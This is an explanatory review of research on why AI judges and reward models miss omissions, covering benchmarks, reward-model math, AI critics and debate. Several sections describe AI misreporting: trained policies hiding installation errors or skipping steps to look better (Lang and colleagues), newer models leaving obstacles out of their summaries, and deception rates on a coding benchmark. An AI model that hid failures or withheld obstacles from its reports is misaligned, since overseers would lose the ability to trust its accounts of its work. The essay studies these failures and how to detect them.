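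An earlier search produced instructions to list the facts in the transcript first and then check each one. They didn't work with reasoning turned off, perhaps because the model had no room to write the list. The same instructions worked much better with a reasoning budget, so the searches may have failed partly because of their low-compute settings.

Fox and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whether the note contains something the judge can check. If a note gives the wrong dose, the judge can compare that dose with the transcript. But a missing allergy leaves no phrase to compare, so the judge has to start from the transcript and check whether the note contains each important fact.

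### Missing lines in a poem

The same weakness appears in a much simpler task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences, and sets of code changes from GitHub. The task required no medical knowledge or judgement about importance, and a short conventional program could solve it perfectly.

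Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. Recall alone would have been a poor measure, because a model could score 100% by copying out the whole poem.

The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%, and the older Mixtral-8x7B only 14.7%. Code changes were the hardest, with no model scoring above 40%. Removing fewer lines made the task harder, perhaps because a model that has started to reproduce a long missing passage can keep going.

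For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes, and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On omissions, their scores were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code, so a model could find it without comparing the two versions. Inserting a line of similar verse would have been a stricter test.

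Fu and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism that transformers, the usual design for language models, use to draw on earlier text. Each piece of text has a key, a list of numbers that attention uses to find relevant text. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so attention has nothing to find there.

To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets:

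| Model | Average F1 without placeholders | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

A row of ten underscores also helped, though less. These results fit the attention explanation but don't establish it, because a placeholder also makes the task easier by showing where to look, which would help a person too. Placeholders aren't a practical remedy, since anyone who could put them in the right places would already know what was missing.

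### How newer models do

At least one newer model has largely solved two of AbsenceBench's three tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI tests easier to reproduce, reran the benchmark on a newer Claude model, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, compared with 72.7% and 96.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. In June 2026, the benchmark's website still listed only the original 2025 models, so its leaderboard doesn't show how well current models perform.

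The result on poems is also evidence against a strong version of the attention explanation. The newer Claude is presumably still a transformer, so gaps in a text can't be impossible for a transformer to detect. A model can look for each line of the original in the copy, rather than for the gap itself.

Scores on the code changes were much lower. The newer Claude scored 23.4% with one version of the test program and 44.7% with another. One version was written directly from the original paper, and the other from a structured description of it. The gap suggests that the scores depend heavily on details of the test, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining failure is due to the model.

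Fu and colleagues point out that AbsenceBench tests only the deletion of exact lines, and that the model sees the complete original alongside. Success on it wouldn't show that a model can find an allergy missing from a clinical note. A note rewords and condenses the conversation, so the judge has to match meanings and decide which of the unmatched facts matter.

Recent models still do badly when they don't have the original. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 452 images from which an essential part of an object had been removed. On average, the models correctly answered 50.6% of the time that the part wasn't visible. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so 70.1% of the time. When the part was there, the models with full figures available were right at least 96% of the time.

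Depending on the model, 21% to 57% of the answers about the altered images described the missing part as visible. The models may be relying on what such objects normally look like rather than on the picture. A critic that knows what should be there can fill in the gap itself, which makes the omission harder to notice. These models were answering questions about images, not judging another model's work, but a judge that reads a note could make the same mistake.

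### Why judging an answer differs from listing what it needs

Suppose an answer key for "words that mean big" contains "large" and "huge", and a reviewer has to decide whether the key is complete. The reviewer can name any word and get a perfectly reliable answer about whether it belongs. The true set might be {large, huge} or {large, huge, vast}:

| Word the reviewer names | If the true set is {large, huge} | If the true set is {large, huge, vast} |
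|---|---|---|
| large | belongs | belongs |
| huge | belongs | belongs |
| tiny | doesn't belong | doesn't belong |
| vast | doesn't belong | belongs |

A reviewer who asks about only the first three words gets the same answers in both cases, so they can't tell whether the key is complete. Only "vast" distinguishes the two sets, and the reviewer has to think of that word before they can ask about it. But if the key had wrongly included "tiny", the reviewer would see it on the page and could find the mistake with one question.

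*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write answer keys and tests for other models. Its central argument is that a reviewer who can test only the candidates they name can't certify that a set is complete, unless they can test everything outside it or have some other guarantee. For example, a reviewer who knew that the true set had three members would know that a shorter key was incomplete, but not what was missing from it.

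The argument is sound but narrow. It applies equally to people, so it can't explain why an AI judge would do worse than a person. It also shows only that a reviewer can't be sure nothing is missing; a reviewer may still think of "vast" and find the omission. A judge with a transcript doesn't have to think of possible omissions unaided, because the transcript contains every fact that the note should include, though the judge may still fail to go through them.

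### How often reviewers found planted omissions

Chen and colleagues tested this with answer keys based on WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They showed models some correct keys, some with two wrong words added and some with two correct words removed, and asked which words to delete or add. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters caught 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 15% of the missing ones.

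The 72-billion-parameter version recovered 37.5% of the missing words, but it proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions to each correct key, compared with 1.2 for the smaller model. Some of these additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the researchers also needed a task with no disputed answers.

In this test, GPT-5.1 received a list of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word that fits the rule. It could see all the candidates and check each one. It caught 94.3% of wrong inclusions and 63.6% of omissions, but it also proposed deletions from 64.0% of the correct keys and additions to 54.4% of them.

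Subtracting the false alarms gives a net detection rate of +0.30 for wrong inclusions and +0.09 for omissions. The 95% interval for omissions runs from −0.01 to +0.20, so the reviewer may not have detected them any better than chance. On the WordNet keys, the net rate was +0.20 for wrong inclusions and −0.27 for omissions.

These net figures are probably too low for both types of error. A detection counts only if the reviewer names the planted word, but any change to a correct key counts as a false alarm. A reviewer that tended to add one random word would get a negative score, even if it sometimes found the right one. Comparing the two types of error is more informative than either number alone, but the comparison still rests on one reviewer model and 114 word lists, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

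### When reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues also compared how well models list a whole set with how well the same models judge one candidate at a time, using F1 scores from 0 to 1. On the word lists, GPT-5.1 without reasoning scored 0.93 when judging individual words but only 0.67 when listing all the words that fitted the rule. The model could clearly identify double letters, so its problem was producing the complete set.

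They then repeated the test with reasoning turned on. They also tried a harder task, in which the models wrote suites of tests to check whether a computer program was correct. The table shows how much better the models were at judging than at producing the list or the tests:

| Task and model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists, GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Word lists, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
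| Test suites, GPT-5.1 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Test suites, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap on the word lists, presumably because it let the models apply the rule to each word in turn. On test suites, it helped Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal, but the increase for GPT-5.1 may be due to chance.

The test suites are weaker evidence about omissions, because the models usually didn't fail by leaving out a test. In a separate check of an open model's suites, most of the failures came from tests that stated the wrong expected result and so rejected correct programs.

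Chen and colleagues also tried to use the models' better judgement to repair their lists. They asked each model for the same list ten times, pooled the answers, and had the model judge every candidate. The final lists were no more accurate overall than a single attempt. Judging can remove wrong words, but it can't add words that none of the ten attempts produced, and the pooled answers contained at most 55% of the correct words.

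### What a reward model can learn from a pair

All these studies tested language models that were following instructions. None gave a trained reward model answers with planted omissions, so the studies leave largely open how well reward models detect missing content. The data used to train reward models does suggest one reason for concern.

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer y is

r(y) = u(y) + w h(y)

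Here h is 1 if the answer includes a particular warning and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much the reward model values the warning, and u covers everything else. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P = sigmoid(u(a) − u(b) + w[h(a) − h(b)])

If both answers leave out the warning, h(a) − h(b) is zero and w disappears from the formula. The same happens if both include it. When the person chooses a, the derivative of the training loss with respect to w is

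−(1 − P)[h(a) − h(b)]

This is also zero whenever both answers include the warning or both omit it. The reward model learns nothing about the warning's value from such a pair, however carefully the person compares the answers.

If each answer independently includes the warning with probability p, then exactly one answer in a pair includes it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half of all answers include the warning, and about 2% when one in a hundred does. If the policy never gives the warning, we can't learn from comparing its answers that people want it.

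Ranking more answers at once reduces the problem, as long as some answers include the warning. If 2% of answers include it, only about 4% of pairs are informative. But about 17% of nine-answer rankings, the longest that InstructGPT's labelers made, contain at least one answer with the warning.

The formula is also a simplification, because a real reward model doesn't have a separate number for each warning. It starts as a language model, which may already associate good medical advice with warnings, and it may learn from other prompts that people value them. The reward model may therefore penalize the omission even when the pair is uninformative, but it has to learn about the warning from somewhere else.

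Asking a person to compare two answers, only one of which contains the warning, may be more useful than asking them to grade a single answer, because they can notice the omission without having to think of the warning themselves. But if labelers overlook the difference and choose for other reasons, the reward model will learn that the warning has no value.

### Do people miss omissions too?

People miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The messages contained planted errors, and the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

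Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their own notes, so the comparison with AI judges is indirect. The physicians also reviewed the messages without the source document, whereas the AI judges had the transcript. The physician study suggests that the asymmetry isn't inevitable, but it is only one study, and the physicians were balanced because they missed most errors of both kinds.

People do better on some other tasks. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document to compare against found about half of the omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of missing words in reports, with a range of 42% to 92%. A missing word is much easier to spot than a missing fact because it often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense.

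A human check is therefore useful, but it doesn't fully make up for the judges' failure to notice omissions. For the same reason, human labels may be unreliable training data about omissions, especially if labelers have little time or don't read the source.

### An omission the judge could find

An AI judge scoring a clinical note has both the transcript that mentions the allergy and the note that omits it. If the judge detected the omission, it could lower the note's score, and a policy in training would receive that score directly. In a GAN that drops modes, by contrast, even an ideal discriminator's scores for the missing images never reach the generator. The difficulty for the judge is finding the omission, so a judge that searches more thoroughly could help even if nothing else about the training changed.

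## What does a policy learn when its critic misses omissions?

A policy can learn to leave things out if doing so raises its score. Researchers have proved this for a simple model of preference training, and have seen trained models say less when the reward depended only on accuracy. There is much less evidence that policies learn not to disclose problems with their work. Current models do sometimes fail to report such problems, but the cause could be something other than a critic that can't detect them.

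### Training on a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses preference training in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened. For example, an agent works on a computer and the evaluator reads a log afterwards. Let s be everything that happened, O(s) the resulting log, and G(s) the true value of s to the evaluator.

Different events can produce the same log, so the evaluator has to guess. If B(s′|O(s)) is the probability they give to events s′ after reading the log, then the value they see is

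G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′|O(s)) G(s′)

The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with G_obs in place of G. Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so given enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, apart from an irrelevant constant. The policy then maximises its average G_obs, called J_obs, instead of its average true value, J.

The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

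- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. It gives the evaluator less reason to underestimate it, but does worse work.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour on the details of last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan what to do next.

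Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Take a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J, and compare it with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows in four steps:

1. For any events, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻.
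2. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy, but a lower J.
3. Its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must therefore be larger, so either its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.
4. If its E⁺ is higher, it shows deceptive inflation, since its J_obs is higher too. If its E⁻ is lower, it shows overjustification, since its J is lower too.

This argument would apply equally to an AI judge that reads the same log and chooses in the same way as a human evaluator.

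### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for general computing. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation with a setting that discards error messages, so a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure more than an open one, by an amount r.

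After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers went in, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. They then value it at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

An open failure is worth −4, so hiding it looks better whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, hiding looks better unless the evaluator assigns at least an 83% probability that such a log conceals a failure.

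The table gives each policy's average value if CUDA installs successfully half the time, h is 0.5 and r is 1.

| Policy | True value | Value the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Install drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. When Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated choices with these settings, the resulting policy hid errors in all ten runs. They also varied h and r, and the policy switched to open logging exactly where the formula predicts. The partial view causes the non-disclosure in this example, because an evaluator who could see the discarded messages would value each policy correctly, and training would then favour open logging.

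A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and h is 0.9. The agent should now install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator would suspect a hidden failure and value the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with open logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours it. This is overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because the log will then show that it hid nothing.

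Another of the paper's examples is closer to a skipped step. The agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log for NumPy normally records only errors, so an empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried it. When the simulated evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log meant success, the trained policy skipped NumPy, and the evaluator overestimated the policy's value by 4.5.

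Lang and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can see and believe. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the case shown in the table, the policy still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards error messages, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much they value each kind of success. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which would be difficult with real people.

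These are tiny simulated tasks, and the agent doesn't write the log. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where an AI reports on its own work, although many users of coding agents rely on such reports. Those cases give the policy more ways to mislead, so the incentive to omit problems could well be stronger.

Their evidence from trained language models includes Wen and colleagues' 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say this research shows that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have a partial view or limited time. The research is useful early support for the theory, but the models are now old.

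### Rewards for accuracy alone

A critic that reads the whole answer can still encourage omissions if it scores only whether the claims are true. Suppose a model could include three claims with a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of being true. Its expected precision is 78% if it includes all three, 88% if it drops the least certain, and 95% if it includes only the first. The highest-scoring answer therefore leaves out two claims that are probably true. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer.

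Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* by training a 14-billion-parameter model to write long factual answers. Their truthfulness reward came from a model that estimated how likely each claim was to be true and averaged the results. Some versions also earned rewards for not contradicting a checklist of verified facts or for including facts from it. The table shows results on LongWiki, a test of long answers on topics from Wikipedia.

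| Factual rewards | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Truthfulness | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Truthfulness and not contradicting the checklist | 0.679 | 0.434 |
| Truthfulness, not contradicting the checklist, and including its facts | 0.552 | 0.681 |

Recall here compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so it measures how much correct information an answer contains, not whether it includes the most important facts.

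This is good evidence that the reward caused the omissions. The other rewards were the same in every trained version, and recall recovered only when the model was also rewarded for including facts. Those other rewards included a penalty for long answers, though, which may have made the drop in recall larger.

The drop in recall was also specific to LongWiki. On two other tests, LongFact and Factory, the model trained on truthfulness alone had about the same recall as the original. It still covered less than the version rewarded for including facts, with recall of 0.633 against 0.776 on LongFact. A precision-only reward can therefore leave a model with less coverage than it could have learned, even when its coverage doesn't fall.

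Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that optimising only for factuality led their model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. To prevent this, they designed a reward with three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is how many of them a web search supports. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before.

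The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the results are averages over six tests. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each model's answers against the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
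| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the model trained on precision alone gave more supported claims than the original. The 1 added to T may have helped prevent very short answers, because a single true claim earns only 0.5, while nine true claims and no false ones earn 0.9. But it adds little reward for going from 25 claims to 40, so it can't fully explain the increase.

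The researchers' clearest measured evidence of a model saying less comes from an earlier stage of training, when they sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The answers also followed two handwritten examples and a new format, so selecting for precision may not be the only cause.

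The precision reward had another problem that claim counts don't show. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but left out most of what the person had asked for. A reward for detail encourages this kind of padding because any true claim counts. Adding the detail term to the precision term produced more supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers less favorably.

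The relevance term corrected this better than the detail term did. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance terms as their main model, which has no direct reward for detail. However, a model can be preferred to the original and still omit things, and no people checked the answers.

### Answer keys with missing answers

An incomplete answer key should teach a policy to avoid the valid answers it leaves out. A correct answer that isn't in the key earns zero, just like a wrong one. Training makes answers with below-average rewards less likely, so the policy should gradually stop giving that answer.

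Chen and colleagues tested this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* with keys written by a language model. They trained pairs of policies that differed only in whether the reward came from the model's key or a reference key, and ran each comparison six times.

In the exact task, the policy had to name a whole number that met a condition, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. A program could list every correct answer. In the lexical task, the policy received a definition with an example sentence and had to give one word with that meaning. The reference key was WordNet's list of synonyms.

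| | Exact task | Lexical task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reference answers in the model's key | 92.6% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy before training | 88.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy after training on the model's key | 95.3% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy after training on the reference key | 97.2% | 91.1% |
| Loss from using the model's key (percentage points) | 1.9 | 18.5 |

The reference key did better than the model's key in every run of both tasks. The gap was much larger on the lexical task, partly because the model's key was much worse there. Another reason is that the untrained policy was already good at the exact task, so the choice of key could make less difference to it.

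The lexical figure may also overstate the loss. WordNet leaves out some real synonyms, and the researchers scored both policies against its lists, which they had also used to train one of them. If 70% of the answers marked wrong for the policy trained on the model's key were actually right, compared with 10% for the other policy, their accuracies would be 91.8% and 92.0%. Nobody checked these answers by hand. The 1.9-point loss on the exact task is much smaller but more trustworthy.

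Even where the loss is real, omissions may not be its main cause, because the keys also contained wrong answers. Before training on the lexical task, about 26% of the answers that the model's key rewarded weren't in WordNet. The key lacked nearly half of all the valid words, but it missed only about 12% of the policy's correct answers, because the policy mostly gave common words, which the key usually included.

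Training didn't suppress the valid answers missing from the key, although Chen and colleagues had predicted it would. Those answers made up 11.2% of the policy's correct answers before training and 12.1% after. With the reference key, which rewarded them, their share rose to 15.6%, so the incomplete key may have stopped the policy from learning to give them more often. But training was short, and the researchers kept 360 of the 2,400 definitions for testing, so the policy might have learned to avoid particular valid words for the training definitions without showing this on new ones.

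Faults in the key still hurt the larger policy. With the same lexical keys, a 14-billion-parameter model lost 32.0 points and a 72-billion-parameter model lost 26.6. The larger model's accuracy also fell from 74.0% to 70.1% after training on the model's key. These experiments show that a bad key can do substantial damage, but they don't show how much of that damage comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

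### Unreported problems in current models

Non-disclosure is the kind of omission that best fits the theory. Suppose a coding agent works around a missing file and then writes a summary for a critic that can't see its other actions. If the critic gives lower scores to summaries that mention problems, the agent scores better by not mentioning the missing file. A critic with access to the full record could reverse that incentive if it detected the omission.

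Current models show this behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

The improvement suggests that the models can often report obstacles but don't always do so by default. We would expect this if training had rewarded summaries that made the work look successful. But a model might leave out an obstacle because it treats the workaround as unimportant, or because it has learned to be brief. OpenAI says that both models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, though this doesn't show that brevity caused the omissions.

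Some published figures on deception don't measure non-disclosure. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software engineering tasks and reports a "passive deception" rate of 64.29%. Here "passive deception" means that the model helped a user who had explicitly asked to mislead other people, for example by inventing test results, not that it stayed silent about a problem.

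Their "active deception" rate of 49.88% is more relevant. Here the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. They count a response as deceptive if the model recognises the problem but still presents the request as achievable. The model withholds what it has recognised, but it also makes a false claim, and the problem is in the user's request, not the model's own work.

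Better evidence is scarce partly because few tests cover omissions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 tests of misleading output from language models. All 50 covered false statements, but only 18% covered omissions.

To test whether a critic's partial view causes non-disclosure, researchers could train two copies of an agent on tasks with known obstacles. The first copy's critic would see only the agent's final summary, while the second's would see the full record of its work. If the first copy reported fewer obstacles, the critic's partial view would be the likely cause. Li and colleagues' comparison of rewards comes close to this test for missing content, but neither OpenAI's results nor SWE-DeceptionBench includes such a comparison for non-disclosure.

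## Does an opposing critic or debater bring omissions to light?

An opposing critic can expose an omission if it has the missing information and can point to something the judge can check. Critics have helped people find flaws they would have overlooked, including missing content in summaries. But some critics can only object to statements in the answer. Most debate experiments also measure whether the judge chose the right answer, not whether anyone named the missing fact.

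### How debate turns an absence into a claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two models argue in front of a human judge. Each model gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each benefits from exposing faults in the other's case.

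In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply supplies a fact that the other side left out, so the judge can assess it without having to think of it first.

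We can write this more exactly. Let x be an answer to a question q, and let y be a fact that the answer might be missing. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge still finds the answer adequate after hearing y, and 0 otherwise. The answer has no important omission if

H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y

A judge working alone would have to check every possible y, but an opponent needs to find only one for which H is 0. For example, a reviewer who hasn't thought of the word "vast" can't tell that an answer key is incomplete without it. If an opponent suggests the word, the reviewer only has to decide whether it belongs.

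The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say researchers must test this claim for each setting. For omissions, the equivalent claim is that hiding an important fact is harder than revealing it.

Even a perfect debate wouldn't list everything an answer left out, because it follows a single line of argument. If the choice of Bali for a holiday depends on getting a passport, neither debater needs to mention the beaches. Debate should therefore expose the omission that decides the question, but it may leave many others unmentioned.

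Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs were given the whole image, and each committed to a digit, only one of which was correct. They then took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier. They couldn't alter the pixels, so the program with the wrong digit could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the one with the correct digit won against all nine wrong digits on 88.9% of images.

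Most of the lies that succeeded claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the honest program couldn't show the judge that a stroke was missing. The rules allowed it to reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke, but to show that a 5 isn't an 8, it would have had to reveal a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke.

### When silence counts against the speaker

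In another of their games, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, the judge can take that as an admission that it is green.

Economists had already studied this kind of inference. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it or say nothing. They showed that under certain conditions buyers learn everything, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

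Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. A receiver then tries to guess the number accurately, while the sender wants the guess to be high.

| Numbers whose senders stay silent | Receiver's best guess after silence | Senders who would do better by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
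| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Every sender with a number above 1 ends up revealing it, and silence reveals the 1. No rule requires disclosure, and the receiver needs no opponent to point out what is missing. But the result needs several assumptions:

- The receiver can verify whatever the sender reveals.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the information.
- Revealing it costs nothing.
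- The receiver knows what the sender wants them to believe.
- The receiver works through this reasoning, and the sender expects them to.

The second assumption often fails for AI systems. If a coding agent's summary doesn't mention an obstacle, the user can't tell whether the agent hid one or never met one. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that information can stay hidden in such cases. Suppose half of all senders never see the number. The silent senders are then this uninformed half, whose numbers average 3, and the informed senders with a 1 or a 2. The receiver's best guess is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.6. An informed sender with a 2 does better by staying silent, because the receiver can't distinguish that sender from those who had nothing to report.

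People also fail to be sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game like the one in the table. Senders usually revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld, so senders benefited from withholding low numbers, and senders predicted these guesses accurately on average. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. People who read an AI system's reports rarely get such feedback about what each report left out.

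An opponent can reveal omissions that an unsceptical receiver would miss. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can reach the right decision when informed parties with opposed interests compete to persuade them. If one party hides a fact, another gains by revealing it. This reasoning is close to the argument for debate, and it also assumes that the opponent knows the fact and can prove it.

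### Critics that helped people find flaws

The earliest substantial evidence that AI critics can spot missing content is in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

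Most of the model's critiques concerned missing coverage. This shows that a critic with access to the source can readily point out omissions, at least when trained on examples. It doesn't show how many omissions the critic missed.

Saunders and colleagues also had people look for flaws in summaries with and without the model's help. Those who saw eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws, though the biggest increase was in minor ones. When the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The hidden flaws included omissions and inaccuracies, and the figures don't separate the two. The writers accepted about the same share of criticisms in both conditions (71% and 73%), so the extra criticisms weren't mostly false alarms.

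Two years later OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers, and that CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per answer.

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked reviewers to check the answer again with its critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers such a low rating 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

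Each of CriticGPT's comments had to quote part of the answer. A critic can report a missing safety check by quoting the line that needs it, but if a whole feature is missing, there may be no suitable line to quote. The summary project handled omissions better in some of its data collection. People who reported an inaccuracy had to highlight the words in the summary, while people who reported missing coverage had to highlight the relevant words in the source.

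McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. They let users adjust the balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages quoted

A larger λ favours longer critiques. Without this search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was partly because reinforcement learning had made it more conservative, so it raised fewer false complaints but missed more real problems.

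### Does debate correct one-sided evidence?

Many debate experiments use a comparison called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. The adviser is usually assigned the wrong answer half the time, so it has a reason to hide evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments by Michael and colleagues in which many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured relevant evidence. Judges were more accurate when two sides debated.

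This most directly supports debate as a remedy for omissions, since it identifies hidden evidence as a cause of the errors. A more capable adviser makes the problem worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports Khan and colleagues' finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

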